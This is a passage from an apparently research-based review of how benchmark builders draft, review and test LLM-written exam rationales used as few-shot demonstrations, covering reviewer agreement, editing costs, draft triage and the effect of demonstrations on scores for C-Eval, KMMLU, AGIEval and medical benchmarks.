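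Explanations that merely restate the answer are an old problem, and people write them too. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined a popular collection of explanations that crowdworkers had written for everyday multiple-choice questions, and judged that 88% added no background knowledge. For example, the answer to a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area is "people", and the explanation is "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area". In a side-by-side comparison, more lenient raters judged that 46% of the human explanations added knowledge, compared with 38% of those from T5, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4.

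Current models write far more fluently than T5, but a model that already has the answer can still pad it out to a paragraph. The same study suggests a way to check for this. For comparison, the researchers wrote sentences that merely joined each question to its answer, such as "Adults use glue sticks in their offices." A draft that adds no information to such a sentence is a restatement, even if it is much longer.

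A draft doesn't always have to discuss every option. For example, a calculation that gives 9:1 rules out the other three ratios. Checking that a draft covers every option matters most for questions that ask which statement is false or which item doesn't belong, and these make up 15% of KMMLU's full collection.

When a draft relies on an outdated rule, the answer key may be outdated too. An exam from 2016 could list 140/90 as the correct blood pressure threshold, and a reviewer who updated the explanation would make it contradict the official answer. Adding the year to the question or replacing the question is better.

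### Right answers with unrelated reasoning

A draft's reasoning isn't necessarily sound just because its final letter matches the key, since the model may have guessed. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They made small but clinically relevant changes to four sets of medical questions and checked whether the reasoning and answers of 14 models changed too.

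One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still wrote about acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide. Across the 11 open models, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases, counting changes to the patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition and whether a symptom was present.

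An unchanged answer is not necessarily a fault, since two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But careful reasoning would normally mention the new fact, and the models' reasoning did so in only 10.5% of cases. That count relied on word matching, which could miss a paraphrase. When the researchers had a model judge the meaning instead, the 72.9% figure rose to 74.3%.

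The researchers also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning itself and had the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. The models could still read the question, so they may have solved it again. For nine of the open models, the researchers also compared answers with and without written reasoning, and the median difference was 0.4 points in favour of no reasoning.

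Most of the open models were small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only the answer letters from the three commercial ones. The 72.9% is therefore weak evidence about a strong drafting model of late 2026. Xu and colleagues also use "decorative" narrowly, to mean reasoning that doesn't drive the answer. Such reasoning can still be true and clear, which is all a demonstration needs. But when the letter doesn't depend on the reasoning, a correct letter doesn't show much about whether the reasoning is correct, so someone has to read the reasoning to check it.

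### Who counts as an expert

*CK12* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese school questions, criticises sets like C-Eval because GPT-4 wrote their explanations, whose quality it calls "relatively hard to ensure". It gives no count of errors in C-Eval's explanations, so it identifies a risk rather than a proven fault. Its own questions come from an education company's question bank, and 74% have explanations that professional teachers had checked. The C-Eval paper had already addressed this criticism by reporting that people revised GPT-4's drafts. However, the revisions could only be as good as the revisers' knowledge, and C-Eval had three revisers for 52 subjects.

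KMMLU's authors reviewed the drafts themselves. They came from universities and AI companies, and they probably did not know gas technology, patent law and food processing well enough to spot a wrong figure in each. They could catch cancelling errors, restated answers and missing options, since doing so mostly takes patience. To catch invented facts and outdated rules, a reviewer has to know the field or look everything up.

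Job titles are an imperfect guide to expertise. Both clinicians in Xu and colleagues' study were board-certified, but they worked in anaesthesiology and the questions ranged across medicine. A test is more reliable, and a benchmark builder has plenty of questions to use. Most of the licence exams in KMMLU require 80% to pass, and candidates averaged 62.6% where records exist. A builder could give each prospective reviewer 30 training questions in the subject and take on those who get at least 24 (80%) right. Even experts need to solve each question before they read the draft, as the very experienced radiologists showed.

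### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first one misses. If each misses 30% of errors, independently of the other, together they miss only 9%. But reviewers who read the same persuasive draft don't err independently, so the real figure will be higher.

Son and colleagues report that their two reviewers agreed on about 87% of questions at first, which leaves roughly 29 of the 225 in dispute. They don't say what the two had to agree on. It may have been which of the four drafts was best, or whether a given draft was acceptable, and the same 87% means very different things in these two cases because people also agree by chance. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

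kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each reviewer judged one draft per question and accepted 85% of the drafts. By chance alone, both would accept 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both would reject 2.25% of the time, so they would agree on 74.5%. With observed agreement of 0.87, kappa is (0.87 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.49.

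| What each reviewer did | Chance agreement | Kappa at 87% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one of four drafts, each equally often | 25% | 0.83 |
| Accepted 85% of drafts, rejected the rest | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Accepted 93% of drafts, rejected the rest | 87% | 0 |

The last row describes two people who approve nearly everything and whose rare objections are unrelated. They would also report 87% agreement.

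Agreement between Xu and colleagues' two clinicians depended heavily on how the labels were grouped. The 98.5% figure comes from treating "no change to the answer" and "ambiguous" as one category. With the labels kept separate, the clinicians' kappa was only 0.25.

Shared suggestions also raise agreement. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were highlighted on their screens. Two reviewers should therefore separately record their own answers and their verdicts on the draft before they talk, and the builder should publish the categories along with the percentage.

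Agreement between reviewers still doesn't show how many errors both missed. To estimate that, a builder can borrow Lim and colleagues' method and plant known errors in the drafts. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they are finding about 80%. If they have also found 40 real errors, and these are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the drafts probably contained 50 real errors, of which ten remain.

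## What drafting and review cost

In the main text of the C-Eval paper, Huang and colleagues don't report hours, pay or an edit rate (the share of drafts that people changed) for their explanations. Son and colleagues cite limited resources as their reason for using models to write KMMLU's rationales, but they don't report these figures either, even in the appendix on how the rationales were made. These accounts therefore don't show how much work the drafting saved. The closest measurements come from people who edited or checked other kinds of text.

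### Editing a draft or writing from scratch

The most direct comparison comes from medicine. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o drafts for others, and typed instructions for GPT-4o to revise its drafts for the rest. Each question got one answer of each kind.

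| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time if changed | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average time if left alone (calculated from the rows above) | – | 21 s | 25 s |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time, but only because the doctors accepted three quarters of the drafts unchanged. When they did change a draft, editing took about as long as writing an answer from scratch.

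Model drafts could save more or less time than this on exam rationales. The doctors' own answers averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for the directly edited ones. At the same pace, the doctors would have needed more than three minutes to write 335 characters. A rationale has to be complete, so it takes longer to write from scratch and a good draft saves more time.

However, the doctors saved some time by accepting imperfect drafts. In one draft, the advice was to wait a week before washing hair in the bath. The doctor would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Reviewers of exam rationales should be stricter, so they would edit more often. The doctors also already knew the answers and needed 21 seconds, whereas a reviewer who solves each exam question first will need minutes.

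The doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. Because much of the editing was trimming, a benchmark builder can avoid some of it by prompting for short drafts. KMMLU used long drafts by choice, which probably slowed its reviewers.

Editing by instruction was slow partly because it took several rounds, with the doctors typing 134 instructions for 51 answers. In five cases the model made the wrong edit, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The method was new to the doctors, and current models probably make fewer such errors. The doctors still found it the least demanding of the three methods, and it left none of the grammar and punctuation mistakes found in nine of the directly edited answers. For a rationale, though, the reviewer would have to reread the whole revision in case the model had changed a correct step.

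### Checking an answer or solving the question

The best figures on checking exam material come from actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. For *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) turned exam questions from 16 actuarial associations into 12,050 test items. They built and checked the set in four months, revising 9.65% of the items, or about 1,160. Checking took about one minute for a knowledge or business-case question, and three minutes for a task in a spreadsheet or the programming language R. At those rates, one person would need about 239 hours, or six working weeks, to check the whole set once. Much of the four months presumably went into sorting more than 100,000 raw questions and converting the chosen ones to a standard format.

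The checkers checked only whether each question was clear and complete and whether its answer matched the original. They had no rationales to read, so one minute is a minimum for reviewing a demonstration, and the 9.65% doesn't measure how often a model's explanation needs revision.

Chen and colleagues also timed people solving the questions. Five people with actuarial training, none of whom had helped to build the set, each spent about 20 hours on a sample of 300 questions, or four minutes per question. Checking the same sample would take about 1.7 minutes per question. A reviewer who solves each question first will spend more than twice as long on it as one who only checks it, even before reading the rationale.

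The five were right only 83% of the time, even with textbooks and software. A reviewer's answer will therefore often differ from the answer key because the reviewer made a mistake, and finding that mistake also takes time.

### How much editors change

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) paid 25 experienced editors about $20 an hour to improve texts by ten open models. Two lead editors checked every submission. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text, but the editors changed 70% on average. Some said rewriting whole sections could be more effective than repairing parts of them.

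The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters and were weak by current standards, so drafts from today's models should need lighter edits. The published texts also can't show how often a draft needs editing, because the editors skipped drafts that needed either no changes or too many. The editors' pay is a useful lower bound for specialist review, because they had backgrounds in writing, translation and similar work, and a specialist in tax or gas technology will usually charge more.

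A benchmark builder who didn't time the editing can estimate how long it took by comparing the drafts with the final versions. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four people with accounting experience each edit the same 200 answers by Claude 3 Sonnet. The editors could consult a correct expert answer to each question. The researchers timed all 800 edits, then looked for a measure of textual change that correlated with editing time.

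Their measure borrows from file compression. A compression program splits a text into phrases, each of which is the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier in the text. The distance from a draft to its edited version is the number of extra phrases the program needs when the edited version follows the draft:

distance = phrases(draft + edited version) − phrases(draft)

Moving a paragraph adds only a few phrases because its words are already in the draft, while writing a new one adds many. When the researchers also put the expert answer in front of the draft, so that pasting from it counted as little work, the distance had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for a standard count of changed characters.

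The distance, however, is a better measure of typing than of time spent. In a second dataset, five translators corrected machine translations. Depending on the translator, the distance had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the number of keystrokes, but only 0.55 to 0.73 with the time taken. It could therefore understate the work of reviewing exam rationales, where a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a regulation and then change one digit. Recording the time spent is a better way to measure the cost.

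### The cost of one demonstration

The cost of an accepted demonstration, in minutes of people's time, is roughly:

cost = reading time × readers + edit rate × editing time + rejection rate × writing time

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to solve a question and read the draft, and that two reviewers do this for every question. They edit 40% of the drafts, at 10 minutes each, and reject 10%, for which an expert writes a new solution in 40 minutes:

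10 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 28 minutes

Without a model, an expert needs 40 minutes to write each solution and a colleague needs 10 to check it, or 50 minutes in total. At that rate, 225 demonstrations, the number in KMMLU, would take about 188 hours, compared with 105 if a model wrote the drafts. At Beemo's rate of $20 an hour, the work would cost $3,750 without a model and $2,100 with one. At $100 an hour, it would cost $18,750 and $10,500.

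The saving survives some changes to these assumptions better than others:

| Procedure | Minutes each | Hours for 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, as above | 28 | 105 |
| Someone also rereads every edited or rewritten solution (10 minutes) | 33 | 124 |
| Reading and editing a draft takes as long as writing a solution (40 minutes) | 36 | 135 |
| Both reviewers read three more drafts per question (3 minutes each) | 46 | 173 |
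| Expert writing and one check | 50 | 188 |

In the third row, editing is no faster than writing, as the doctors found, but drafting still saves more than 50 hours. The fourth row resembles KMMLU, where people chose among four drafts. If both reviewers read all four, most of the saving disappears.

Drafting stops saving time when experts must rewrite about 65% of the solutions, if everything else stays the same. At that point, some drafts would be both edited and rewritten. If reviewers instead edited every draft they kept, the threshold would be 67%. For comparison, TSNBench's experts discarded 29% of its model-written questions.

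Reading takes 20 of the 28 minutes, and it took a similar share of the doctors' time, about 21 of 28 seconds. A better drafting model reduces only the editing and rewriting, so even a perfect draft would take 20 minutes to review as long as two people read every one.

The formula leaves out the work of finding reviewers. In a benchmark with 45 subjects, 105 hours is 140 minutes per subject, or about 70 minutes for each of two specialists. At the actuaries' pace, the 30-question entry test suggested earlier would take two hours, which is longer than the review. For such small jobs, a recent pass in the relevant exam is a more sensible requirement. Writing the solutions by hand also requires finding specialists, so this work hardly affects the comparison, but it helps explain why researchers end up reviewing the drafts themselves.

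Collecting the drafts can also take a lot of time. Son and colleagues requested 4,500 drafts from GPT-4 by hand. If each took a minute to request and copy, the job took 75 hours, almost as much time as the drafts save in the example. A short program that sends the prompts automatically avoids nearly all of this work.

### A few hundred solutions or many thousands

In the example, drafting with a model saves about 83 hours, or two working weeks, across 225 demonstrations. That would help a small university group, but a company could easily pay experts to write them. If a benchmark builder has good reason to want human-written demonstrations, cost is a weak argument against them.

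The time saved matters more when a builder wants thousands of reference solutions, for example to train models or grade their reasoning. For 10,000 solutions, model drafting takes about 4,700 hours and expert writing about 8,300, a difference of nearly two years of one person's work. Many groups could afford the drafting but not the expert writing.

Both approaches become unrealistic for a much larger set. At 2,000 hours a year, writing solutions for KMMLU's 208,522 training questions would take about 49 working years with model drafts and 87 without them. A builder working at that scale has to accept most drafts unread and decide which ones people should read.

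### Choosing which drafts to read

The cheapest signals come from the drafting stage, such as a mismatch with the answer key or disagreement among several drafts about the answer. Reviewers could also divide the reading by skill. Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or patient counsellors could check a model's answers first and pass the risky ones to a doctor. For exam rationales, a careful generalist could first deal with restated answers and arithmetic slips, then leave the specialist to check the facts.

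A program can also learn which answers people tend to change. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out the best rule for a limited reviewing budget. It sends an answer to an editor when:

probability of an edit > α + β × cost of reviewing

The number α sets how selective the rule is in general, and β rises when the budget is tight. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.01 per minute, a draft that takes 10 minutes to review needs a probability above 30%, and one that takes 30 minutes needs a probability above 50%.

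In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so the program has to estimate them. Mirrokni and colleagues tested this on answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to questions from four benchmarks. The answers arrived in batches of ten, and the editor could review at most five from each batch. A small language model turned each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned from the editor's decisions which patterns in the numbers were associated with an edit. After 250 batches, this method had the lowest rate of missed edits on all four benchmarks. It did better than prompting Llama to pick the answers for review or to estimate the probabilities itself.

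The result applies only partly to exam rationales. In these experiments, an answer was labeled as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark. A person who reviewed 200 of the answers agreed with this label for 193, so it was a reasonable way to label factual answers. But in an exam benchmark, comparing final answers with the answer key already finds the wrong ones, and the experiments didn't cover bad explanations that lead to the right answer.

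The method's guarantee also applies only to wasted reviews, meaning those that lead to no change, and not to missed errors, because the program gets no feedback on skipped answers. With the settings in the experiments, the rate of wasted reviews can exceed its target by at most 11 divided by the number of batches. That is 4.4 percentage points after 250 batches. For 225 demonstrations in 23 batches, it is 48 points, so the guarantee is very weak at that size.

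Confident errors are the main danger. If a wrong but fluent, well-organised draft looks like the ones reviewers usually accept, the program will give it a low probability of needing an edit and skip it. Since nobody reads the draft, the program can't correct its estimate and may go on skipping similar ones. Reviewers can make this worse by letting errors pass as "not completely wrong", as the doctor did, because the program then learns to treat those kinds of errors as acceptable.

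A builder can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the skipped drafts. If they read 60 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5% (the usual 95% upper limit is about three divided by the sample size). Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 drafts without an error, or about 50 hours at 10 minutes each, which is little work for a set of 10,000 solutions. A set of only 225 demonstrations doesn't have 300 drafts to sample, so people should read them all.

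## Whether demonstrations and their quality change scores

Selecting and correcting demonstrations takes hours of skilled work, so a benchmark builder will want to know whether it changes scores. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested the value of expert selection by comparing GPT-4's results with two sets of demonstrations. Clinicians had helped Singhal and colleagues choose the first set, and the second was five questions drawn at random from the same dataset.

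| Dataset | Random | Chosen with clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam), five options | 78.63% | 78.24% | −0.39 |
| MedQA, four options | 81.38% | 82.33% | +0.95 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 72.36% | 71.36% | −1.00 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 74.40% | 74.00% | −0.40 |

The US part of MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so 0.39 points is five questions and 0.95 points is twelve. A score near 79% on a test this long has a standard error of about 1.15 points, or 15 questions. That is roughly how much the score would typically change if the test had used other questions of the same kind.

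A comparison of two prompts on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. With *d* such questions, the standard error of the difference is about √*d* questions. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 school maths problems with and without demonstrations. Between the two conditions, 183 answers (14%) changed between right and wrong, but the total number correct differed by only one. At that rate, the standard error would be 13 questions on MedQA and 24 on MedMCQA. The clinicians' lead of 12 questions on four-option MedQA is well within chance. On MedMCQA, the clinicians' examples scored 42 questions out of 4,183 lower than the random examples, which is the largest difference in the table relative to its standard error.

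However, the random examples came from the same exams and had official answers. They also changed with every test question, so one odd example could do little damage. They showed answers without explanations, and Nori and colleagues don't say whether the clinicians' examples kept theirs. The result therefore provides evidence about choosing questions, but hardly any about correcting explanations. Having examples did help, as GPT-4 scored only 74.71% on five-option MedQA without them.

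### Adding rationales on C-Eval and AGIEval

Huang and colleagues tested most of their models on C-Eval twice, once with five answer-only demonstrations and once with the same five plus the revised rationales. The figures below come from the second version of their paper, dated 17 May 2023, and some changed later. C-Eval Hard is a subset of eight subjects in maths, physics and chemistry.

| Model | C-Eval, answers only | C-Eval, rationales | Hard, answers only | Hard, rationales |
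|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7% | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude-v1.3 | 54.2% | 54.2% | 39.0% | 39.2% |
| GLM-130B | 40.3% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 21.4% |
| LLaMA-65B | 38.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 21.4% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 33.3% | 25.4% | 27.3% | 15.4% |

The weaker models' scores fell a lot, but probably not because the rationales misled them. A model that reasoned badly but always chose a letter would score about 25%. Chinese-LLaMA-13B scored 15.4% on the hard subjects, so many of its outputs must have contained no usable answer. Huang and colleagues left two other models out of the comparison for this reason, and suggest that models can't make use of rationales in a prompt if their instruction tuning didn't include any.

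GPT-4's average stayed flat, but its scores in some subjects changed a lot. Its score rose from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics. A typical subject has around 200 test questions, so each gain amounts to fewer than 20 questions, and with 52 subjects a few gains of that size would occur by chance. But one would expect written working to help in these two subjects. Huang and colleagues point out that many of the other subjects need little reasoning, and that extra steps may lower scores there.

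C-Eval can't show whether the demonstrations themselves made the difference, because two things changed at once: the prompt contained rationales, and the model wrote out its own working before it answered. Zhong and colleagues separated the two in AGIEval by also testing models without demonstrations, both with and without an instruction to reason. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Zero-shot, answer only | Zero-shot, reasoning | Few-shot, answers only | Few-shot, rationales |
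|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 35.7% | 47.7% | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| SAT maths | 64.6% | 95.0% | 71.8% | 89.6% |
| Chinese law (knowledge questions) | 33.4% | 31.9% | 41.3% | 40.4% |
| Chinese college entrance physics | 39.0% | 45.5% | 43.5% | 54.5% |
| Published average of 20 tasks | 56.4% | 58.4% | 59.2% | 61.3% |

Adding demonstrations to reasoning raised GPT-4's average score by about one point. The published averages show a gain of 2.9 points, but they give the zero-shot average as 58.4%, while the twenty zero-shot reasoning scores in the same table average 60.0%. The twenty few-shot scores average 61.2%. GPT-4 did better with demonstrations on 15 tasks, equally well on one and worse on four, three of which were maths.

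MATH accounts for most of the losses. The drop from 35.7% to 15.1% is easy to explain, because a chat model often writes some working without being told to, and examples that contain only answers discourage it. The drop from 47.7% to 25.3% is harder to explain, because those examples did contain working. ChatGPT lost only 1.8 points in the same comparison, but it received the examples as one continuous text, while GPT-4 received them as earlier turns in a chat. Zhong and colleagues chose continuous text for ChatGPT because it had trouble following the pattern of the examples in chat form. The chat format may have hurt GPT-4 more than the content of the solutions did.

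ChatGPT wrote the explanations for seven of the tasks, and on average these explanations did not raise scores. Zero-shot reasoning did not raise scores on six of the seven either, so the tasks' subject matter is a more likely cause than ChatGPT's having written the explanations.

Explanations helped GPT-4 more on a Brazilian exam. In *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023) used three demonstrations, with explanations based on high-school teachers' discussions of the questions. They tested the models on the 2022 exam, which was newer than the models' training data. Adding the explanations raised GPT-4's score on 118 questions from 80.51% to 87.29%, a gain of five correct answers in maths and three in science. Two weaker models improved in maths but lost more elsewhere, and their totals fell by about 2.5 points. Nunes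 and colleagues also added an instruction to explain each answer but did not test reasoning without demonstrations, so the instruction alone might have produced much of GPT-4's gain.

### Reasoning, knowledge or format

There are three main explanations for how a worked example helps. It may teach the model a way of reasoning that it wouldn't have used otherwise. It may supply knowledge, such as which facts matter in a given field. Or it may only show how to format the answer, in which case a better scoring program would help just as much.

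Cheng and colleagues found strong support for the format account in maths. They tested open instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K's school maths problems and the 5,000 test problems of MATH. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. All the models wrote out their working, which controls for the problem in C-Eval.

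Cheng and colleagues found that zero-shot prompting scored higher on GSM8K than prompting with any number of worked examples, once the scoring program read the boxed answer. The standard program took the last number in the output as the answer and so misread many zero-shot solutions that boxed their answer. This had made the eight worked problems that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 seem to help. Cheng and colleagues also blanked out parts of the examples and scored the results with the original program. The benefit shrank as they removed more, but even the closing phrase "So the answer is" helped somewhat by itself.

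Seven ways of selecting examples, from random choice to preferring long solutions, beat zero-shot by at most about 0.2 points on GSM8K, and nearly all did worse than zero-shot on MATH. Solutions written by stronger models (Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1) worked better than the usual ones and in a few settings beat zero-shot, for instance when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions on MATH. But replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B's scores, so it can't have been learning much from their content.

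Weak and older models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B) did improve significantly with examples even under the corrected scoring, presumably because they couldn't produce the steps unaided. This reconciles the new result with the older ones, because worked examples probably did improve reasoning in 2022, and later models learned to reason the same way in training.

Cheng and colleagues tested only maths, though, where demonstrations hurt GPT-4 on AGIEval. On the law and Chinese-language tasks, demonstrations raised GPT-4's scores by between about five and nine points when it reasoned, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't rule out such gains. Format also can't explain all of Nori and colleagues' results, because they set GPT-4 to output a valid answer letter even without demonstrations, and adding demonstrations still raised its score by nearly four points.

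*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for the knowledge account. In it, models estimated patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from their records. It scored them by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The mean was 0.552 with a bare question, 0.563 with an instruction to reason and 0.648 with worked examples. Since ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients, a tidier output format or a different scale wouldn't raise it much.

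The models' explanations changed too. With examples, Qwen3-8B discussed signs of neurological illness or delirium in 80% of cases, compared with 13% with only the instruction to reason. Without examples, it relied on broad risk factors such as high blood pressure and diabetes. It evidently learned from the examples what to look for, and demonstrations written for a specialised exam might have the same effect. But 0.648 is still a poor score, and the task is less familiar to models than most exams.

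### Deliberately wrong rationales

Demonstrations can raise scores even when their reasoning is wrong. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that examples with invalid steps kept 80% to 90% of the performance that valid ones gave. It mattered much more that the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, where completely illogical rationales scored nearly as well as valid ones and better than answers alone. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) found that longer chains of steps raised scores even when they included misleading information.

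Newer models are equally tolerant, at least of a few bad examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) covers tests on ProverQA, a set of logic problems, with eight examples in each prompt. The researchers altered none of them, some of them or all of them. On the easy problems, the results were:

| Model | No examples | Eight intact | Four altered | All eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
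| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.0% | 96.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.5% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The examples clearly helped the smallest model, and the altered examples helped it just as much. For both Llama models, averages over five runs varied by more than the differences between the last three columns.

Bad examples can do more harm in large numbers. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), wrong answers and rationales made hardly any difference with four or five examples, but forty examples with noisy rationales halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates. In the researchers' view, what a model learned in training outweighs a handful of examples, but not a long and consistent run of them.

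An exam benchmark with five demonstrations per subject is in the safe range, so correcting their reasoning will probably not change scores measurably. That is reassuring for users of C-Eval and KMMLU, whose demonstrations may well contain errors that reviewers missed, but it weakens the case for paying specialists to fix every step for the sake of the scores. The remaining risk is factual errors. These experiments mostly used arithmetic and logic, where a mistake in one problem has no bearing on the next, but a demonstration that gives the wrong legal limit for noise could mislead a model on every test question about that limit.

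A benchmark builder can easily check whether revising model-written drafts changes scores by testing a model with each version as demonstrations. C-Eval has enough questions to distinguish a difference of a little over one point from chance, but Huang and colleagues report scores only for the revised rationales.

Rejected drafts may be worth keeping. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) proposed putting valid and invalid rationales side by side in the prompt. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tried a version of this with seven models on four maths datasets. They showed each model eight questions, each with a wrong solution, labelled as wrong, followed by a correct one. This beat ordinary worked examples in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. Some of those tasks involved marking or repairing solutions.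 For solving new problems, the average gain was 1.6 points.

Fourteen ordinary examples of about the same total length did worse in more than 80% of cases, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the benefit. Adding an explanation of each mistake slightly lowered the scores on average. A builder could therefore reuse a failed draft without asking a specialist to explain what is wrong with it. However, Alazraki and colleagues didn't compare any of these prompts with zero-shot prompting, so the method may only be a better form of few-shot prompting, which strong models may no longer need.

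### Who still uses demonstrations

Reasoning models are usually prompted without demonstrations. DeepSeek reported at the release of its R1 model in January 2025 that few-shot prompting consistently lowered R1's performance, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format instead. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports the same effect in more models. On AIME 2025 (a maths competition) and GPQA Diamond, worked examples lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model tested, and more examples lowered it further. Irrelevant examples or an unfamiliar style are unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers chose examples relevant to each problem and some of the models had trained on solutions in exactly the same style.

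Few-shot prompts are still common for base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. For its May 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba tested the base models on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples. Cheng and colleagues left base models out of their experiments because the models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction, problems that examples can prevent. A carefully built prompt may also prevent them. The base version of GPT-4 gained only 0.9 points from examples on five-option MedQA, where the prompt ended with an open bracket that left room only for a letter.

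*EffiReason-Bench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, still offers demonstrations as an optional setting, with few-shot tests of 1, 4, 8 or 12 examples alongside its main tests. GPT-4o drafted the examples and people checked them for clarity and correctness, much as in C-Eval. In multiple-choice examples, the rationale also briefly explains why the wrong options are wrong. The researchers used each fixed list of examples word for word for every model, and made deliberately noisy versions to test how much scores depended on the examples' quality.

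Curated rationales don't always help when builders use them as training data, either. In the dementia study, the same kind of rationales that improved the prompt had failed as training material. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports cases where models trained only on answers did better than models trained on rationales. The researchers examined 100 questions that only the answer-trained models got right, and in 75 of them the rationale-trained model's own faulty rationale had led it to the wrong answer. Correctness matters more in training data than in a five-example prompt, since a model that trains on thousands of rationales has many chances to learn their mistakes.

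## Whether demonstrations favour the model that wrote them

People use exam benchmarks mainly to compare models, so even a small effect of the demonstrations matters if it helps one model more than others. A model may follow examples in its own style more easily. If so, demonstrations written by one company's model will make that company's models look slightly better than they are. The drafter advantage is the extra score a model gets because it or a closely related model wrote the demonstrations.

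C-Eval's results show no sign that GPT-4 benefited from its own demonstrations, although it drafted all the rationales and has the top score in the original paper. GPT-4 did no better with the rationales than with answers only, and neither did Claude-v1.3, from a rival company. This is weak evidence against an advantage, though, because Huang and colleagues tested neither model with rationales from another source.

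### A model's own explanations and human ones

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, compared GPT-3.5's own explanations with human-written ones as demonstrations for GPT-3.5. They gave the model five training questions with their correct answers and prompted it to explain how to reach each answer. They discarded any explanation that didn't lead the model back to the answer and used the rest as demonstrations, a method they call Self-Explain. The human-written explanations were for the same questions.

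| Test | Human explanations | GPT-3.5's own | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55.6% | 57.5% | +1.9 |
| MedMCQA | 53.1% | 53.2% | +0.1 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 56.1% | 58.5% | +2.4 |

Zhao and colleagues propose an explanation based on a hypothesis from psychology, Endel Tulving's encoding specificity, which holds that people remember something more easily when the situation resembles the one in which they learned it. They suggest that a model likewise reasons better from examples that resemble its training data, and that its own explanations come close to this. In support, they report that in a version of the method with more varied explanations, accuracy on MedQA was 59.6% when GPT-3.5 had explained the right answer and 59.4% when it had explained a randomly chosen wrong one. The wording of the explanations may therefore matter more than their content.

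However, the gain on MedQA is only 24 questions, which could be luck because GPT-3.5's answers change a lot with the prompt. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, found that about 22% of its answers to school maths problems changed between right and wrong when the demonstrations were switched. At that rate, the standard error on MedQA would be 17 questions.

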